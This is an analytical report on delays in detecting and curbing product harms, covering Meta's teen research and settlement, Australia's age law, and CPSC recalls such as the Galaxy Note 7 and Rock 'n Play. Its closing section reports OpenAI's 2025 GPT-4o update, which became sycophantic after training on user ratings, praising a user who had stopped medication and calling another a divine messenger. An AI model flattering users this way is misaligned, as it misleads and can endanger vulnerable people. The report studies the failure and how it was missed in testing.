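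The information needed for the Facebook study existed long before anyone used it. The study's last survey was in spring 2008, and the dates when colleges got access were on Facebook's front page or in its records. A researcher who suspected a problem could have done much the same analysis about four years after Facebook's release, when the site had around 100 million users. By the time Braghieri and colleagues published theirs, more than half the people in the world had a social media account.

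## What companies knew and what made them act: social media

Braghieri and colleagues had to estimate Facebook's effect on students from old college surveys that did not record who used the site, but the company knew who used it, when and for how long. Facebook's parent company, renamed Meta in October 2021, also owns Instagram, and its staff found signs that Instagram was harming teenagers about two years before the public heard of them. Meta did not agree to its most far-reaching changes for teenagers until August 2026, during a trial.

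### How evidence stays inside a company

Unlike drug companies, social media companies in the United States have no general duty to report harms to a regulator. They own the records of what people do on their platforms, choose which studies to run and decide which results to publish, so a company can keep a finding private by doing nothing. Merck's internal e-mails about Vioxx also came out through lawsuits, but Merck had to give the FDA its trial results.

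A company can also avoid learning whether its products cause harm. Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, who had researched virtual reality at Meta, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. In written answers afterwards, Sattizahn (2025) said that lawyers reviewed research on sensitive topics at every stage, and often told him that a study could not go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data. Savage (2025) said that Meta had no blanket ban on research about children under 13, but that legal reviews made such research much slower. She was the only researcher working on young people's use of Meta's headsets, but she still needed special permission to study under-13s for a project meant to lower the minimum age from 13 to 10.

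Meta called the pair's claims nonsense and said it had approved nearly 180 virtual reality studies on topics such as youth safety since 2022. That statement and Savage's account could both be true, since she complained of delay and difficulty. Companies also have an incentive to avoid such research, regardless of what happened to particular studies. The privacy group EPIC notes that the states suing Meta relied heavily on the company's own research. Other companies could reasonably conclude that they should do less research unless a law requires it.

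Working with outside academics only partly solves the problem. Before the 2020 election, Meta let academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company, writes Michael Wagner, the project's independent evaluator, in Tech Policy Press's *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. He called the arrangement "independence by permission". UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) reports that one study from the project had 30 authors, 12 of them current or former Meta employees, and that all its measurements came from Meta's own systems. The study removed about 3 of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, on a platform Meta had already cleaned up. Its results may be accurate, but they can't show how the platform would affect people without that cleanup.

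Research that a company permits can also take years to come out. The large deactivation experiment described earlier, which was part of the same project, ran in the fall of 2020, and its results on people's moods came out in 2025.

### Research on teenage girls and the 2021 leak

In 2019 and 2020, Facebook's researchers surveyed and interviewed teenagers about Instagram. In a 2019 presentation, they told colleagues that the app made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls.

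The company kept this research to itself. In March 2021 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a House committee that, according to the research he had seen, using social apps to connect with other people could benefit mental health. In August two senators asked for the company's internal research on young people, and it sent them a six-page letter that contained none. The Wall Street Journal published the findings on September 14, using documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before she left. Haugen testified to the Senate three weeks later.

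The leak led Facebook to pause a project that officials had failed to stop. In May 2021, 44 attorneys general urged Facebook to abandon a planned version of Instagram for children under 13, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). Facebook continued the project for four months, then paused it 13 days after the Journal's article.

The research was weak evidence that Instagram caused harm. Facebook replied that "one in three" referred only to girls who already had body image issues. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram helped than said it made the problem worse. The researchers had also asked teenagers how they thought the app affected them, without comparing them with people who didn't use it. Such answers, like spontaneous reports about a drug, can justify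 an investigation but can't establish the cause. Nobody outside the company could investigate them until the leak, however.

### Project Mercury

In 2019 the company also began a study called Project Mercury to measure how its apps affected polarization, news consumption, well-being and daily social interactions, according to Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* (2025). In 2020 the company's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to see what happened when people deactivated Facebook for a week.

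The public learned of the study on November 21, 2025, from a brief that lawyers for school districts filed in a federal lawsuit against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat. The documents were not public then, so readers saw only the passages that the plaintiffs had chosen. Readers can tell the quotations from the accusations in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

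According to the quoted passages, the main result was that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. One researcher wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that staying silent would resemble tobacco companies keeping what they knew about cigarettes to themselves.

The plaintiffs allege that Meta ended the project because it disliked this result, which it dismissed internally as a product of the "existing media narrative" about the company. They also allege that Meta later lied to Congress by saying it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

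Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of cherry-picking quotes. According to Fast Company, he explained that the study failed to overcome "expectation effects", a weakness of every experiment that asks people to quit. Meta also pointed out that the result merely matched other published deactivation studies.

Stone's objection is reasonable, and the finding was no longer new after Allcott's 2018 experiment. A study of Facebook users in general would not have shown Congress how much Instagram harmed teenage girls, so the alleged statement could have been misleading without being strictly false.

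But the flawed method was a reason to run a better study, which Meta could do more easily than anyone else. It could have changed the feed for a random group of users, without telling users which version they had, and then asked both groups about their mood. That would have removed most of the effect of users' expectations on their answers.

A company that abandons studies after unwelcome results also distorts the public evidence, even if every study it publishes is sound. Suppose a product lowers well-being by 0.1 standard deviations, and a company runs many studies whose estimates vary around that figure with a standard error of 0.1. About one study in six will show a benefit by chance. If the company publishes only those studies, they will show an average benefit of about 0.05 standard deviations, even though the product does harm.

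### From the states' lawsuit to a settlement

Attorneys general opened a joint investigation of Instagram in November 2021, two months after the leak. In October 2023 dozens of them sued Meta, some together in federal court and others in their own states' courts. They alleged that Meta had designed its apps to drive compulsive use, misled the public about the risks, and illegally collected data from children under 13. They focused on design partly because American law largely protects platforms from liability for what users post. In an order published by FindLaw, the federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, dismissed some claims but let much of the states' consumer protection case continue.

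Juries in two other cases reached verdicts first, both in March 2026. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, won what Fortune (2026) calls the first jury verdict in the country against Meta over child safety. In August a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to address harms to young people, and EPIC puts the total judgment at nearly $1 billion.

A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. In June, a judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7, and YouTube is also challenging the verdict (So, 2026, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*).

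If social media raises the rate of depression by 8%, as the Facebook study implies, it causes only about 7% of the depression among its users. Such statistics could never show that it probably caused one person's illness, a problem that had helped Merck in the Vioxx cases. But the Los Angeles jurors also heard evidence about this woman's own life, and California law required only that a company's negligence be a substantial factor in the harm. Their verdict is therefore poor evidence of how often social media harms other people.

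Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat settled some school districts' claims before trial. Thousands of similar lawsuits were still pending in late August, when TikTok agreed to pay $400 million in a separate settlement with the Justice Department, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026).

Gonzalez Rogers ruled in June that the states' main claims should go to trial. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey began presenting their case on August 18. Eight days later, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories for up to $17.1 billion, paid over ten years. The judge approved the deal for 29 states the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Texas reached a separate deal worth more than $1 billion. Florida and New Mexico joined neither deal. Meta denied the allegations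 and admitted no wrongdoing. Individuals and school districts can still sue.

People close to the case disagree about why Meta settled. In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), James Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media credits the evidence emerging at the trial and a bill pending in California. Meetali Jain, who directs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, thinks Meta wanted to spare Zuckerberg from testifying. The money was probably not decisive. According to CDD's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine*, each year's payment equals roughly ten days of Meta's profit, or about 100 days' profit in total. By comparison, Merck's main Vioxx settlement was worth nearly two years of the drug's sales.

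### What Meta has to change

Meta had introduced Teen Accounts with some automatic protections in 2024, a year after the states sued. The settlement makes many protections legally binding, most of them for ten years, and adds new ones. Some protections become stricter if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent rules.

| Feature | Rule for users under 18 | If rivals accept equivalent rules |
|---|---|---|
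| Daily limit | 2 hours across Instagram and Facebook | 1 hour |
| Night block | midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Notifications | none from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours | no change |
| Counts of likes | hidden by default | no change |
| Filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | banned | no change |
| Feed | option to turn off personalization | no change |

Only a parent can lift the daily limit and the night block. Messaging stays available at night, and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the two hours. Platformer describes the stricter daily limit as one hour for each app, so a teenager could still spend two hours a day between Instagram and Facebook.

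Meta must also check the age of every user in the participating states within a year. After two years, its methods may misclassify no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults. For those aged 13 to 15, the limit is 3%, or 5% for methods that Meta develops itself. Teenagers who cheat the check do not count toward these limits.

Nearly $5 billion of the money depends on a condition that the rivals can meet by settling, becoming subject to equivalent laws, or complying voluntarily and verifiably. The condition can lapse if a new app with similar functions attracts at least 5 million teenagers for at least half an hour a day, four months in a row.

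Linking Meta's rules to its rivals' makes sense because a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok, and the limit may do them no good if they spend the same amount of time there. But Meta also gains if its competitors face the same restrictions, and within hours of the settlement it published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to join. Platformer objects that Congress should decide such matters, not a "social media cartel". Matthew Lawrence, one of the experts in Hendrix's *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (2026), worries that the rules could keep out new platforms built on a less addictive model. In November 2026, AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) still described the roughly $18 billion from the two deals as a potential total.

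### Criticism from both sides

Many child safety advocates think the settlement is too weak because it leaves the recommendation algorithm in place. Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, another of Hendrix's experts, points out that teenagers will get the personalized feed unless they turn it off, and that very few users change such settings. Autoplay also stays on by default, and infinite scroll remains. The time limits reduce exposure, but an hour on Instagram will be about as harmful as before. Torrez told Fortune that New Mexico had won more in court, including a ban on romantic and sexualized chatbot conversations with minors.

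Cooper and Lawrence also criticize the independent audit. As they read the settlement, the auditor will check whether Meta has installed the limits and age checks, but does not have to find out whether teenagers sleep better or feel less depressed. Cooper adds that the auditor and the states could measure harm if they put it in their work plan. Otherwise, Meta could comply fully for ten years without anyone knowing whether the settlement had helped.

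The digital rights group EFF (2026) objects that the settlement is too intrusive. Adults must also go through age checks, and new users who decline will get the restrictions meant for teenagers. Meta has to limit how many teenagers it mistakes for adults, but not how many adults it mistakes for teenagers, which encourages it to err toward classifying users as teenagers. If it misclassified 3% of 200 million adult users, 6 million adults would have to appeal or accept the limits.

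EFF also fears that a state attorney general could push Meta to hide more about sex and health from teenagers, since states can now take the company to court over how it applies its rules on content unsuitable for them. Meta has previously used such rules to remove information about abortion pills, and has applied them inconsistently to posts about breast cancer. EFF is also concerned about privacy, because a parent who supervises an account will see the usernames of everyone who messages the teenager. That could expose teenagers whose parents are hostile or abusive, though it could also help parents notice an adult stranger.

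Both groups of critics dislike Meta's use of personal data to hold people's attention, and EFF says that users of all ages should be able to choose a non-personalized feed and turn off autoplay. Making such a feed the default for everyone would change the product itself without requiring age checks. But Cooper warns that chronological feeds also have drawbacks, and Meta would presumably have fought much harder against losing its main way of keeping users' attention.

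The law scholar Clay Calvert argues in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026) that settlements always involve compromises and rarely satisfy advocacy groups. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the audit, because measuring harm would have cost Meta little.

### Australia's law

Australia restricted social media without first proving in court that any company had caused harm. Its parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act in November 2024, about a week after the government introduced it.

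The law covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, X and YouTube, but not services mainly for messaging, games or education. Parents can't give a child under 16 permission to have an account. Companies can't accept only a government identity document as proof of age. A company that breaks the law faces a fine of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, roughly five hours of Meta's profit by CDD's figures. Children and their parents face no penalty.

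This route took about 13 months from the bill's introduction to enforcement, while the American one took 34 months from the states' lawsuit to the settlement. The law applied to rival platforms at the same time, so no company had to wait for the others. But it does not change the platforms' design, so a 16-year-old gets the same feed as before.

Australia's experience also shows that measuring compliance instead of use can be misleading. In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, but the surveys described earlier found that most children under 16 were still using social media.

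### How long each step took

Instagram launched in October 2010. By the time its researchers made their 2019 presentation, it already had more than a billion users.

| Step | Date | Time since Instagram's launch |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders have enough evidence to justify investigation | 2017 at the latest | about 7 years |
| Researchers tell colleagues about body image | 2019 | about 9 years |
| Project Mercury's deactivation study (on Facebook) | 2020 | about 10 years |
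| The Wall Street Journal publishes the leak | September 2021 | 10 years, 11 months |
| States sue | October 2023 | 13 years |
| Australia passes its law | November 2024 | 14 years, 1 month |
| Project Mercury becomes public | November 2025 | 15 years, 1 month |
| Australia enforces its law | December 2025 | 15 years, 2 months |
| New Mexico and Los Angeles verdicts | March 2026 | 15 years, 5 months |
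| Meta settles with the states | August 2026 | 15 years, 10 months |

Secrecy accounts for the smaller part of this delay. Facebook kept the body image research private for about two years, and almost five more passed between the leak and the settlement. If Facebook had published the research at once and the later steps had taken just as long, the settlement would have come in about 2024. Instagram had more than a billion users, so those two years still amount to over 2 billion user-years, though teenagers account for only part of them.

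Secrecy probably lengthened the later stages too. The plaintiffs had to sue before they could demand Meta's documents, and then argue over which ones the public could see. Project Mercury stayed private for about five years. Publishing it in 2020 would have added little to the scientific evidence, but legislators and juries may pay more attention to a company's own finding than to a similar finding by academics.

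Meta has still not acknowledged that its products harm teenagers' mental health. If attorneys general count as regulators, official acknowledgement came when they sued Meta in October 2023, 13 years after Instagram's launch. Any reduction in harm will come later. Meta has a year to start checking its users' ages, so the new limits may not reach all the teenagers they are meant for until the second half of 2027, almost 17 years after the launch.

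## Getting a dangerous product out of use: consumer recalls

Meta can put its new limits for teenagers into effect by changing its own software, but a company that has sold a million dangerous heaters has to find the owners and persuade them to act. A heater can also stay in use far longer than a withdrawn drug, because its owner doesn't need a new prescription to keep using it. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees recalls of most household goods.

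### From an injury to a recall

CPSC does not approve most products before sale, so a recall usually begins with evidence that people are getting hurt. For decades, emergency departments have voluntarily sent CPSC records of injuries involving consumer products, without patients' names, according to Senator Markey's office (2026). People can also complain to the agency directly.

The maker often hears of a problem first. The law requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to inform CPSC immediately if they have good reason to think that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. They have 24 hours after obtaining such information, according to CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions*, but a company that is truly uncertain may spend a reasonable time investigating. Unlike a drug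 company, which must report even events that it doesn't blame on the drug, a toaster maker has to judge whether the toaster is hazardous before the 24 hours begin, so a delay in reaching that conclusion delays the report.

CPSC staff then open a case and decide whether the product probably has a defect that creates a substantial hazard. This took more than three months in 60% of 131 cases from 2016 to 2019, and more than a year in six, according to *Actions Needed to Improve Processes for Addressing Product Defect Cases* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A company can skip this step by agreeing to a recall at once.

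Next, the staff and the company negotiate a plan for warning people and offering them a refund, a replacement or a repair. CPSC can order a recall, but only after an administrative hearing, and the company can then challenge the order in court. GAO found that most such cases took more than a year and one took almost seven, and the product usually stayed on sale during that time. CPSC brought only six such cases between 2010 and 2020. Companies know this, which gives them a strong position in the negotiations.

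Once the company and CPSC announce the recall, selling the product becomes illegal. CPSC staff check that shops have taken it off the shelves. The company is supposed to report its progress every month, but a quarter of companies sent in fewer than half of these reports.

A recall can take a long time even when the injuries are easy to recognize. Public Interest Network's *Safe at Home* (2024) describes a juicer that could burst during use and cut people. The company recalled 469,000 of the juicers in June 2023, after two years and 261 complaints, 47 of which involved injuries.

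### What CPSC may say about a named product

Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act restricts what CPSC can tell the public about a particular company's product. The agency must first notify the company and normally give it at least 15 days to comment. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that releasing it is fair. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the restrictions also cover documents requested under the Freedom of Information Act, according to a CPSC proposal in the Federal Register.

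The main argument for the rule is that a false accusation can ruin a company, especially a small one with a single product. Many early suspicions turn out to be wrong or minor. Only 46% of the cases that companies and others reported to CPSC led to a recall, an official said in CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts* (2018). One of the four commissioners in office in 2020 worried that the agency could use public warnings to embarrass a company or pressure it in negotiations. Companies may also report problems more readily if they expect CPSC to keep the reports private.

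The consumer group Public Citizen argues that the rule leads CPSC to issue vague warnings that don't name the product, because a company that objects can force the agency into long and expensive litigation. The group's *CPSC Should Be Allowed to Name Deadly Products* calls for Congress to repeal the rule and adds that no other federal health or safety agency works under such a restriction. The FDA's public reports of suspected reactions, for example, name the drug, although many of the drugs will turn out to be blameless.

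Section 6(b) does cause delay, as its critics say, but CPSC's own reluctance to issue warnings has probably mattered at least as much. From 2010 to 2020 it issued only six press releases about products whose makers had not agreed to a recall. In 2025, with section 6(b) still in force, its warnings covered about 119 more potential recalls, judging by figures in Product Safety Letter's *An Analysis of Consumer Product Recalls in 2025* (2026).

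### The Galaxy Note 7

Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phone went on sale on August 19, 2016, according to Fortune (2016). Twenty-seven days later, on September 15, Samsung and CPSC recalled about 1 million phones in the United States because their batteries could overheat and catch fire. CPSC's *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones* (2016) lists 92 American reports of overheating, or about one for every 11,000 phones, including 26 reports of burns and 55 of property damage. At that rate, Samsung would have had to run about 33,000 phones for several weeks before release to have a 95% chance of seeing one overheat.

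Samsung offered customers new Note 7s with a different battery, and some of those caught fire too. On October 13, it recalled every Note 7 in the United States, about 1.9 million including the replacements (CPSC's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* (2016)). CPSC was then investigating six reports of replacement phones overheating, and Samsung had stopped making the phone earlier that week, according to Pocket-lint's *Samsung reveals how many Note 7s have overheated since first recall*. Samsung later concluded that the two batteries, which came from different suppliers, had different manufacturing faults. The quick recall was still the right decision, because an investigation lasting months would have left a million dangerous phones in use. But refunds would have been safer than replacements, since Samsung didn't yet fully understand the problem.

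Samsung's count of incidents also changed between the two recalls, from 92 reports to 96 by October. Since 23 of the 96 were new, about 19 of the original reports must have been removed. The number of burns fell from 26 to 13. Samsung was right to recall the phone, even though some of the early reports were presumably mistaken.

Samsung also used software updates to restrict the phones remotely. The first limited how far the batteries could charge. In December 2016 Samsung announced another that would stop the remaining American phones from charging at all. By Samsung's count, people had already returned more than 93% of the phones sold in the US, which left at most about 130,000. The carrier Verizon initially refused to send out the update because some customers might have had no other phone to use in an emergency during the holidays. Disabling a product remotely can therefore endanger people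 who depend on it.

### The Rock 'n Play

In October 2009, Fisher-Price, owned by the toy company Mattel, began selling the Rock 'n Play, a sleeper that held a baby on its back at a 30-degree angle. It marketed the product for overnight sleep, although pediatricians had long advised parents to put babies to sleep on a flat surface. Before release, 62 infants tried it at home. The company consulted one doctor, who was not a pediatrician, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021).

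A larger trial would hardly have helped to reveal the danger. Fisher-Price eventually sold about 4.7 million sleepers, and about 100 infants reportedly died in them, or 1 for every 47,000 sold. At that rate, a trial would have needed around 140,000 infants to have a 95% chance of including one death. But research on car seats, which have a slightly steeper angle than the sleeper, had already found that infants sleeping in them could have life-threatening trouble breathing. Fisher-Price's safety committee raised the question of the infant's position three times before release, but the company never did the research to answer it.

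People outside the company soon raised similar concerns:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2010 | Australian regulators tell Fisher-Price that babies should not sleep in the product unsupervised |
| 2011 | Canada stops Fisher-Price from marketing it as a sleeper |
| December 2012 | Fisher-Price learns of an infant's death in September 2011 |
| February 2013 | A pediatrician writes to the company that routine sleep in the product is unsafe |
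| February 2018 | CPSC first tells Fisher-Price that the product may be unsafe, after its staff count 15 deaths |
| April 12, 2019 | Fisher-Price recalls all 4.7 million |

CPSC also missed an early chance to keep the sleeper off the market. In 2010 it proposed limiting the angle of infant sleep products to five degrees, which would have ruled out the Rock 'n Play. After Fisher-Price objected, CPSC exempted inclined sleepers and left them to a voluntary industry standard. A Fisher-Price engineer led the committee that wrote the standard, which allowed angles of up to 30 degrees, the same as the Rock 'n Play's.

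The recall came about partly because, in early 2019, CPSC mistakenly gave the magazine Consumer Reports data about deaths linked to the Rock 'n Play. When the magazine said it would publish the data, Fisher-Price decided within days to recall the product. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform found that neither the company nor CPSC had been planning a recall before that.

By any reasonable standard, Fisher-Price had detected the danger by December 2012, when it had a report of a death, a report of a baby who had stopped breathing, and warnings from two foreign regulators. So the detection delay was at most three years and two months, and the acknowledgement delay was at least six years and four months. Sales were about $10 million in 2011, and the company expected $26 million in 2013. Since it took in at least $200 million in all, it probably sold most of the sleepers after learning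 of a death.

When Fisher-Price announced the Rock 'n Play recall, just over 30 deaths had been reported. CPSC's *Fisher-Price Reannounces Recall of 4.7 Million Rock ‘n Play Sleepers* (2023) put the total at about 100 by January 2023, including at least eight infants who died after the recall. So about 60 of the infants had died before the recall but were missing from the original count. Fisher-Price says it could not confirm the circumstances of some deaths, or even that the product was a Rock 'n Play. Publicity about a recall can prompt mistaken reports as well as reports from families who only then recognize what may have happened.

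### Why one recall took weeks and the other nearly a decade

| | Galaxy Note 7 | Rock 'n Play |
|---|---|---|
| Time from release to first recall | 27 days | 9 years, 6 months |
| Units recalled in the US | 1.9 million | 4.7 million |
| Reported harm at first recall | 26 burns, 55 cases of property damage | over 30 deaths |
| Price | $850–$890 | $40–$149 |
| Returned or otherwise corrected | over 93% after two months | under 10% after four years |

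The Note 7's fires began within days of its release and left little doubt that the phone was at fault. Deaths in the Rock 'n Play, however, could readily be explained without blaming the product. The autopsy of the infant who died in September 2011 found no specific cause, and the death was attributed to sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), a term for unexplained infant deaths during sleep.

About 3,400 American infants die suddenly and unexpectedly each year, or roughly 9 in every 10,000. If one infant used each of the 4.7 million sleepers, around 4,200 would have died even if the sleeper had been safe, some of them while asleep in it. A hundred deaths in the Rock 'n Play therefore could not prove that it was dangerous, just as heart attacks among people taking Vioxx could not prove that the drug had caused them. CPSC got stronger evidence by hiring an expert to study how infants might roll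 over and suffocate in inclined sleepers. The expert concluded that the sleepers were unsafe. The research took nearly a year, and Fisher-Price could have commissioned a similar study before selling any sleepers.

Samsung acted sooner because of the differences in how the harms came to light. It also got more of its products back, largely because they were easier to trace. Each phone had its own identification number, and phone companies knew most of the owners because they sent them bills. The Rock 'n Play was harder to trace because parents bought it at Walmart, at Target or on Amazon, and many later gave it to friends or sold it second-hand. The sleepers that people kept could not be disabled remotely, but phones connect to a network, so Samsung could disable the ones that were not returned, as an AI company can take a faulty model off its servers.

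By March 2023, Fisher-Price had corrected about 465,000 sleepers, including unsold stock, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2023). In CPSC's *Eight New Deaths in Rock ‘n Play as Tragedies Mount* (2023), a commissioner blamed the low number on inadequate incentives and too many hurdles for parents. But a baby uses a sleeper for only a few months, so parents had probably thrown away or stored most of the older ones.

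The recall seems to have been more effective than the 10% suggests. About 92 infants died in the nine and a half years before it, or nearly 10 a year, compared with at least eight in the following three years and nine months, or about 2 a year. The count may still omit some later deaths, as it once omitted most of the earlier ones. Even a perfect recall could have prevented only the deaths that came after it, so a recall in 2013 could have prevented many more.

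### How many recalled products come back

The correction rate is the share of recalled units that people return, repair, replace or destroy. In practice, companies mainly count units for which someone used the official remedy. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) analyzed 865 product cases it closed between 2013 and 2016. The overall correction rate was 65%, but that included stock in warehouses and shops, which companies can easily find. Among products that people had already bought, the rate was about 6%.

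| Products already sold to consumers | Correction rate |
|---|---|
| All products | 6% |
| Priced under $20 | 4% |
| Priced $1,000–$4,999 | 15%, or 33% without one very large recall |
| Priced $10,000 or more | 32% |
| Recalled by press release | 6% |
| Recalled by direct notice to virtually all buyers | 50% |

Cheaper products have lower correction rates, as one would expect, since few people will mail back a $10 toy for a refund. More worryingly, CPSC also found lower rates for products with a higher risk of injury. Its staff didn't explain why, but possibly the worst cases involve companies that resist a recall and then put little effort into it.

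Direct notice by mail, e-mail or telephone almost certainly helps, but less than the gap between 6% and 50% suggests. A company can contact all its customers only if it knows who they are, which is more likely for expensive products and those that people depend on. Two of the most successful recalls in the data involved transmitters for calling for help in an emergency. The difference was smaller in a 1981 survey about a recall of gas water heaters, in which 57% of owners who had heard of the recall through the media checked their heater, compared with 74% of those who had also received a letter. XL Associates and Heiden Associates' *Recall Effectiveness Research* (2003) reviewed this survey, among others, for CPSC.

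A 1978 CPSC study of 97 recalls found that a recall was likely to be very ineffective if the product had been in distribution for more than five years, had an average useful life of under two years, cost less than $2, or had sold more than 100,000 units. In 1988 the economists Dennis Murphy and Paul Rubin found that the time between the end of sales and the recall also helped predict the correction rate. The Rock 'n Play had been on sale for almost ten years and had sold 47 times the 1978 study's threshold of 100,000 units, so a low correction rate was predictable.

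Correction rates are low partly because some people throw a product away without telling anyone. In a survey from around 1980 about hair dryers that contained asbestos, 85% of hair dryer owners had heard of the danger, and 44% of those had checked their own. About a fifth of those who checked, roughly 32 people, found that they had a dangerous one. Twenty-seven of them stopped using it, but only five used the official remedy.

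If the owners who didn't check were just as likely to have a dangerous dryer, the survey implies that:

correction rate = 0.85 × 0.44 × 5/32 ≈ 6%

share no longer in use = 0.85 × 0.44 × 27/32 ≈ 32%

The survey was small, but a correction rate of 6% could clearly accompany a much larger reduction in use. The correction rate can also overstate the reduction, because CPSC counts people who request a repair kit and doesn't know whether they install it. In a report to Congress on 32 recalls, CPSC estimated that about a quarter of the people still using the products had contacted the company. Even if all of them then stopped, most owners may have continued using the products.

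Many owners probably never heard about the recall. Makers of durable infant and toddler products must supply registration cards, but in comments published by the Consumer Federation of America (2018), six consumer groups doubted that most people would fill in and mail them. The groups suggested that shops could register products at the checkout. This would probably help more than better press releases, though shops would have to keep more data about their customers.

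### Recent recalls and changes at CPSC

CPSC announced a record 422 recalls in 2025. The largest included about 5 million above-ground pools with straps that small children could use as footholds to climb in. CPSC linked the pools to nine drownings. SharkNinja recalled about 1.8 million pressure cookers that could burn people, Midea recalled 1.7 million air conditioners that could grow mold, and Anker recalled more than 1.1 million power banks that could catch fire. All of these products had first gone on sale at least five years earlier, and some of the pools dated from 2002, so correction rates would be poor if they followed the pattern in the older studies.

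Recalls of children's sleep products also rose, from 6–15 a year in 2015–2022 to 38 in 2025, according to Deseret News (2026). By then Congress had banned inclined sleepers, which gave CPSC a clear rule to enforce. A record number of recalls could reflect stricter enforcement or more small sellers, not necessarily more dangerous products. Many recalls are small or involve plain breaches of existing rules. In December 2026, for example, CPSC (2026) announced a recall of high chairs that lacked a required restraint.

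In May 2025, President Trump fired CPSC's three Democratic commissioners. A federal judge briefly reinstated them, but an appeals court upheld the firings in September 2026 (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members* (2026)). By the time the judge closed the case on November 30, two new commissioners had restored the quorum, the minimum number of members the commission needs to make formal decisions.

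The Consumer Product Safety Commission had about 545 employees in the 2024 fiscal year and requested funding for 459 in 2026, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions*. The administration has twice proposed moving the commission's work into the health department. In May 2026, 139 groups and other stakeholders asked Congress to keep the commission independent (Consumer Federation of America's *139 Stakeholders Urge Congress to Protect the Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026)).

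In CBS News' *A mom pushed for a toy regulation after her baby died*, two former commissioners say that cuts at the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) are harming consumers. Its acting chairman, Peter Feldman, claims "unprecedented enforcement results" in the agency's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). The number of recalls and warnings partly supports him. But issuing a warning about a product that breaks a known rule is easier than investigating an unfamiliar hazard, and if the agency does less of that investigation, it may be years before anyone notices.

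To expand its hospital data, CPSC has also asked large hospital systems for the records of every emergency patient, including names, birthdates and addresses. Senator Markey's office published a letter objecting that the agency needs identifying details for fewer than 1% of the injuries it tracks. More records could help CPSC find rare injuries sooner, and it could collect most of those records without names. They would be less useful for detecting harms like the Rock 'n Play's, because a doctor who attributes a death to SIDS may not write down what the baby was sleeping in.

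## AI chatbots: how quickly harms have been found and reduced

An AI company can replace a faulty chatbot model for all its users in about a day, whereas most recalled Rock 'n Play sleepers were never returned. OpenAI did so in April 2025, less than a week after it released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users. It is taking much longer to establish whether chatbots contribute to delusions, dependence and suicide, and whether the changes companies have made are helping.

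### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In early 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company rolled out an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the replies users reported. The model told one person, who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, that it was proud of them. It told another person that they were a divine messenger.

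OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made its chatbot more sycophantic. During training, the model writes responses, the company scores them with a set of reward signals, and the model becomes more likely to produce responses like those that scored well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

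OpenAI checked the combined update in four ways before releasing it. Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding. Safety tests covered questions about suicide and health but concentrated on what malicious users could do with the model. Expert staff tried the model, and a small group of users received it in an A/B test. None of these checks measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI had trained the model to please users, and the A/B test partly measured whether it did, using ratings, preferences and usage, all of which flattery can improve.

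Some of the expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and they were mostly worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had no rule that such doubts could block a release, and it gave more weight to good test results than to a few people's impressions. It later called this the wrong decision and said that problems with a model's behavior could block future releases even when test results were good.

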